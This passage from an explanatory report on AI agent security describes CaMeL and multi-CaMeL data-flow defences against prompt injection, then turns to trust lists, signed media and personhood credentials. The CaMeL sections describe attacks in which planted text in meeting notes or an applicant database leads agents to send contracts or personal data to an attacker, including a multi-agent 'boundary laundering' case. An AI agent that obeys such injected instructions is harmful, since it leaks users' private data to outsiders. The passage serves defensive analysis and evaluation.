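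The table puts all email in the high-risk group, so Ana would still receive 40 requests a day. She would get far fewer if the agent asked only when an address or attachment came from an untrusted source. To do that, the software has to track where each piece of information came from.

### How CaMeL tracks information

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), published by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2025, does this tracking. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. One plans the agent's actions and is never given untrusted text, while the other processes untrusted text and cannot use tools.

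Suppose Ana asks her agent to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him the draft contract. CaMeL works as follows:

1. The planning model reads Ana's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract Bob's address, fetch the contract and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program one line at a time. It tags the notes as untrusted because other people can edit them.
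3. The reading model extracts Bob's address. The program accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, so the reading model cannot return a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the notes.
5. Before sending the contract, the interpreter applies the company's policy. If the address belongs to a known contact, it sends the email. Otherwise, it asks Ana.

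If an attacker has added a line to the notes requesting every contract, the planning model never receives that line, so it cannot add that step to the program. The attacker might still cause the reading model to return the wrong address for Bob. Willison's original design would not have caught this, but CaMeL's tags do, because the interpreter prompts Ana before using an unknown address.

CaMeL keeps the user's authority separate from other people's text, which Tymshare's compiler could not do. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk had already formally defined confused-deputy attacks and related them to rules on how untrusted information may affect a program.

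The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller report an early completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, the single-agent test that Peters-Gill and colleagues later adapted. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 was 13.4 points.

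Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If the notes say that the contract has moved to another folder, an ordinary agent can look there, but CaMeL's agent can do so only if the original program allowed for it.

CaMeL also requires someone to write and maintain the policies, and its creators say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not check the text it shows to the user. A summary could repeat an attacker's request to forward a file, and Ana might then forward it herself.

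### Tracking information between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent read the database, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted. It sent the summary to the coworker and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

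The researchers call this boundary laundering because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They fixed it with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains information from a tool, such as a database or web page. That information must be sent as data, with its tags attached, and is never passed to the receiving agent's planning model.

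In the multi-agent injection tests, protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining successful attack involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

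Multi-CaMeL works only if every agent follows its rules and takes instructions from a single parent. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but Ana's agent does not control agents at a hotel or a payment company. Data-flow tracking therefore does not yet solve the problem of long delegation chains between companies.

The tracking can also miss some of the ways untrusted data affects a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, describes such a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program sets a value to "safe" and changes it to "unsafe" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter never runs the line that changes the value, so the value keeps its trusted tag even though the email's contents determined it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps an agent takes, but cannot add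 new ones.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Fides, a system that labels information by how secret and how trustworthy it is and enforces rules based on those labels while the agent runs. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive action, such as the recipient of a payment. NeuroTaint is designed to follow untrusted information through both the language model and the conventional software around it.

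### How to find out which protections are enough

Better incident records would show where companies should start. For each incident involving an agent, a company could report whether the attacker stole a credential, misled the agent, or did both, and whether the agent had more access than it needed. If stolen credentials and excessive access caused most of the damage, the priority would be to give agents their own short-lived, narrow credentials. If most incidents involved attackers misleading agents whose access was properly limited, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Companies that cannot tell an agent's actions from its creator's in their logs would have to fix that first.

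Researchers also need much larger tests with attackers who can adapt. Suppose a company's agents read 50,000 outside messages a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack. If 0.4% of the attacks succeed, a rate that GPT-5.5's results do not rule out, an attack would succeed about every five days. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds, testers would need roughly 30,000 independent attempts with no successes.

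The same attackers should attack agents that have narrow permissions and approvals, and agents that also use data-flow tracking. Testers would count completed tasks as well as successful attacks. If narrow permissions and approvals stopped nearly every attack, few companies would accept CaMeL's 13-point loss in completed tasks. If attacks still regularly succeeded, companies would have to accept that loss or keep agents that read outside messages away from private data.

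## Who decides which keys and identities are trusted?

An agent with a verified identity and narrow permissions still can't be used on a website that refuses to recognise it. Signed models and photographs have the same problem, because anyone who checks a signature needs a list of trusted parties, and somebody has to keep that list. Critics fear that list keepers will shut out small developers and publishers, or expose people who need to stay anonymous. Defenders reply that anyone should be able to enrol, that there can be several competing lists, and that a credential can prove one fact about its holder without revealing their name.

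### Who keeps each list

Five people hold the root keys of Sigstore, the signing service that Google recommends for models. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) explained that the project had chosen them from different companies and regions, and they would create the keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. One was Santiago Torres-Arias, who Nesbitt notes also helped create Sigstore. The keys sign a file that lists Sigstore's other valid keys, including its certificate authority's. Changing the file requires three signatures by default, so two dishonest keyholders cannot change it on their own, and the project can survive losing two keys.

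Developers also need an account with a login provider that Sigstore accepts, such as Google or GitHub. Accounts are free, so almost anyone can enrol, but if a provider suspends an account, its owner can no longer sign under that name. The owner could switch providers or, according to Sigstore, sign models with an ordinary certificate instead, but users would then have to learn the new identity.

C2PA, the industry group behind Content Credentials, keeps the main list of trusted certificate authorities for signed media. According to C2PA (2025), the list was internal and unofficial until it set up a conformance programme. The maker of a camera or editing program now submits its product for a security evaluation. If the product passes, a certificate authority on the list can issue it a signing certificate, though C2PA says the product may first have to supply evidence from its hardware. According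 to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, an older, interim list stopped accepting certificates on 1 January 2026.

Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that companies in the first phase only had to assert that they met the requirements. This makes joining cheaper for small developers but gives viewers less assurance. Many open-source projects would find it difficult to provide hardware evidence, because anyone can run a modified version of the program. A project not on the trust list can still sign files, but checking tools will not recognise the signer.

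IPTC runs a separate list for news publishers. It says its certificates confirm a publisher's identity and are not a judgement of its editorial position. It names the BBC, CBC, WDR, DW and AFP as publishers from the first phase. All five are large, which fits the critics' worry about small publishers, but the programme is young and IPTC says more publishers will follow.

For remote attestation, the chip maker decides which processors can sign a report that customers will accept. On servers, the customer still chooses which software to approve, but on personal devices the company that makes the device or its operating system may choose that too. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) criticises two examples, Google's Web Environment Integrity and Apple's Private Access Tokens. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have let websites demand proof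 of a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Mozilla argues that if websites had admitted only approved browsers, building a new one would have become virtually impossible. Private Access Tokens hide the visitor's identity but require a device that Apple controls.

### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare sits between many websites and their visitors, so its decisions about agents matter more than those of any single site. In August 2025 it introduced a "signed agents" category. Lee's *The age of agents* lists three conditions: users direct the agent, its requests carry Web Bot Auth signatures, and it follows Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

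Critics mostly accept the signatures but object to Cloudflare's list of agents. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) calls the signature standard the right building block. But he says that operators must also reach a minimum volume of traffic for Cloudflare to list them, and that Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic drops off. This could keep new agents off the list, since they may need recognition before they can attract users.

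Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* quotes a blunter objection from the developer Jordi Montes: "Get on their list or get treated like a trespasser." Montes wants agents to prove who delegated a task to them, using open standards that no single company controls. Ingram notes that Montes runs a payment service for agents and so has an interest in their spread. Ingram also recalls that Cloudflare once stopped serving KiwiFarms, a forum notorious for harassment. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made that decision even though he called it a dangerous one for an infrastructure company to make. Few people missed KiwiFarms, but the case shows that Cloudflare can cut off a site on its own judgement.

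Cloudflare responded by proposing a registry format, a plain list of addresses where websites can find agents' public keys. Anyone could publish such a list. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* explains that a website could import several lists, so it could admit an agent that Cloudflare had left out. This answers the technical objection but does less to limit market power, because many website owners will probably keep their provider's default settings.

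### What signed media reveals about its maker

The human rights group WITNESS has worked inside C2PA and supports provenance, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, describes seven invented scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them at length. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs an editing program, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, intending to stay anonymous, but the file includes her name.

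Leaving out the name may not be enough. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes its identity from footage of a conflict, but the file still records which tool was used to sign it. Few people in the region use that tool, and the organisation has used it to publish other videos under its own name, so a hostile government can work out where the footage came from.

WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* lists two of the standard's guiding principles as a partial safeguard: the specifications must not require anyone's identity, and they must let people remove sensitive information. These principles govern how the standard is written, but they don't bind governments. As the WITNESS report points out, a government could make journalists register with a national authority before they receive credentials, without any change to the standard.

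Viewers can be exposed too, because a server that helps check a file may record their network address. The Content Authenticity Initiative says trusted timestamps remove the need to ask a server whether a certificate is still valid, but checking tools missed Nikon's revoked certificates because they skipped that check. The photographer's device may also have to contact a server to get the timestamp.

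Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares ways to hide the signer. The certificates C2PA uses always let the issuing authority recognise the ones it issued, so each method leaves a different gap:

| Method | Can viewers link two photos to one signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
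| A new certificate for each photo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signatures (BBS) | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly |

Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each photo. With the zero-knowledge method, a photographer signs normally, and software then replaces the signature with a proof that the picture is unchanged and that a trusted authority issued the certificate. This would suit a news agency that wants to protect its photographers even if the agency receives a court order. Paquin has built a prototype, but existing checking tools cannot read its output.

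If the certificate is hidden, viewers can't look it up on a revocation list when the key is later found to have been stolen. The method hides only the signer, so a location or an unusual tool recorded in the file could still identify the photographer.

### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, without revealing the holder's name. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and 30 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Microsoft, present it as an alternative to CAPTCHAs, which AI can solve, and to passport uploads, which reveal far more than a website needs.

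Several cryptographic designs could meet their requirements. A simple one would work like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government, using evidence from the offline world. The issuer checks that it has not given this person a credential before.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs it in a disguised form, without seeing the number itself.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone hashes the secret number together with the forum's name. The result is the person's pseudonym there.
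4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a number the issuer signed.

A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given forum, so the forum can limit each person to one account and keep out people it has banned. A dating site would receive a different pseudonym for the same person, and the two services could not match the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help. An AI agent could also carry such a proof to show that it acts for a real person.

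Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each limited to one credential per person, so that no single institution can shut someone out everywhere. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open at most five accounts. An operator who wanted 10,000 fake accounts would need the credentials of at least 2,000 people.

Many of the objections appear in the paper itself. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on government records would exclude them at first. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Even where the credential is optional, people without one might find that others dismiss what they write.

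The credential also does not show that a person is at the keyboard, because its holder can sell it or let an AI use the account. Adler and colleagues accept this but argue that the limit still reduces the scale of deception, since someone running a romance scam with one verified profile will reach fewer victims than someone with hundreds.

Privacy is also harder to achieve in practice than the definition suggests. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for letting a person vouch for each program that visits a website, acknowledges that the issuer sees when someone collects new tokens. If only three people collect tokens in the minute before a visit, an issuer that compares records with the website can narrow the visitor down to those three. A token also identifies its issuer, which reveals the holder's country if each country issues its own tokens.

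### What companies have built since

World ID is the best-known working system. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that nobody enrols twice. *BioBind* (2026) reports that its face check for returning users runs on the user's phone. A separate draft design would move a face check to a protected area of a cloud server, where the software would have access to the raw images. Its users would have to trust the server's hardware and whoever wrote the closed face-matching program.

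In June 2026 Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). As Mozilla describes the design, a website needs to know only that a visitor cannot make unlimited requests, not that the visitor is human. A company that already knows the visitor, such as a paid VPN service, acts as an "Anchor" and issues tokens. A "Moderator", often the website itself, exchanges a token for a credential with a hidden balance and can raise or lower that balance according to the visitor's behaviour. The Moderator learns that one of its trusted Anchors vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

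*The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) accepts most of the cryptography but expects power to concentrate among the Anchors. It describes a "ratchet" in which a token at first only lets people skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry tokens, each website has a reason to treat the rest with more suspicion, until people without tokens can hardly get in, even though nobody decided to require them. Archive crawlers, security researchers and Tor users would suffer most. The critique also predicts that people will sell tokens and that companies will respond by tying them to approved hardware, much as Web Environment Integrity would have done.

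Mozilla replies that any website could become an Anchor, that each Moderator would choose which Anchors to trust, and that visitors without tokens could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in. It concedes that Moderators serving many websites could concentrate power. Hiding the Anchor also makes a careless or corrupt one harder to catch. Mozilla proposes adding up encrypted reports so that a website learns how much abuse came through each Anchor without learning which visitor used it. The ratchet is still a prediction, because PACT is a design that nobody uses yet.

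### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Who can exclude someone | What the gatekeeper can see | Can outsiders detect a bad decision? | Where a refused party can turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | Sigstore and login providers | The account behind each signature, which is public | The log shows wrongly issued certificates | Another provider, or an ordinary certificate |
| C2PA trust list | C2PA and listed authorities | Which certificate signed a file | The public list shows approved products | Another list, if checking tools accept it |
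| Remote attestation | The chip maker | Which chips it has certified | Rarely, unless researchers break a chip | Another maker's chips |
| Signed agents | Cloudflare and each website | Agents' visits to sites Cloudflare handles | The public directory shows approved agents | Individual websites, or another registry |
| Personhood credentials | Issuers and the services that choose among them | Who enrolled, but not where they use the credential | Audits might find false credentials | Another issuer |
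| PACT | Anchors and Moderators | An Anchor sees whom it endorsed | Planned scores would show abuse by Anchor | Another Anchor, a CAPTCHA or a login |

Public logs and lists help against fraud, as their defenders say, but do little for people who are unfairly shut out. A lab can spot an impostor's certificate in Sigstore's log. If Cloudflare turned down a harmless agent, however, Cloudflare's directory would look the same as if the agent had never applied.

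Refused parties mostly have to find an alternative, because few systems offer appeals. Lee's announcement describes how to apply for Cloudflare's list but not how to contest a refusal, and Mozilla's design has no appeals process either. Finding an alternative is enough for a developer who can switch login providers, but it helps little if most websites rely on one company's list. The critique of PACT calls for an appeals process before launch and a promise never to penalise visitors without tokens. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Human Rights In Standards*, similarly call for oversight that continues after a standard is finished, based on WITNESS's time in C2PA.

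### How to find out who gets shut out

List keepers could publish how many applications they receive, how many they refuse and why, and how long applicants wait, with separate figures for small organisations. Researchers could check these figures by submitting the same well-behaved agent through a new company and an established one. If both were accepted equally often and equally fast, the accusation of gatekeeping would be much weaker.

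Researchers could also measure the ratchet, and the best time to start is before PACT launches. Each month, they could visit the same 10,000 websites with two identical browsers, adding tokens to one of them once tokens exist. If websites block the browser without tokens more and more often as adoption grows, the results will show that the critics were right while websites can still change course.

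A privacy trial could ask 50 photographers to publish signed pictures under their own names and then submit other signed pictures anonymously, using default settings for some and Paquin's methods for others. Investigators would try to match the anonymous pictures to the photographers. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. If investigators did much better than that even against the strongest method, dissidents would be safer sharing unsigned pictures, and platforms would need to avoid treating a missing signature as a sign of fraud.
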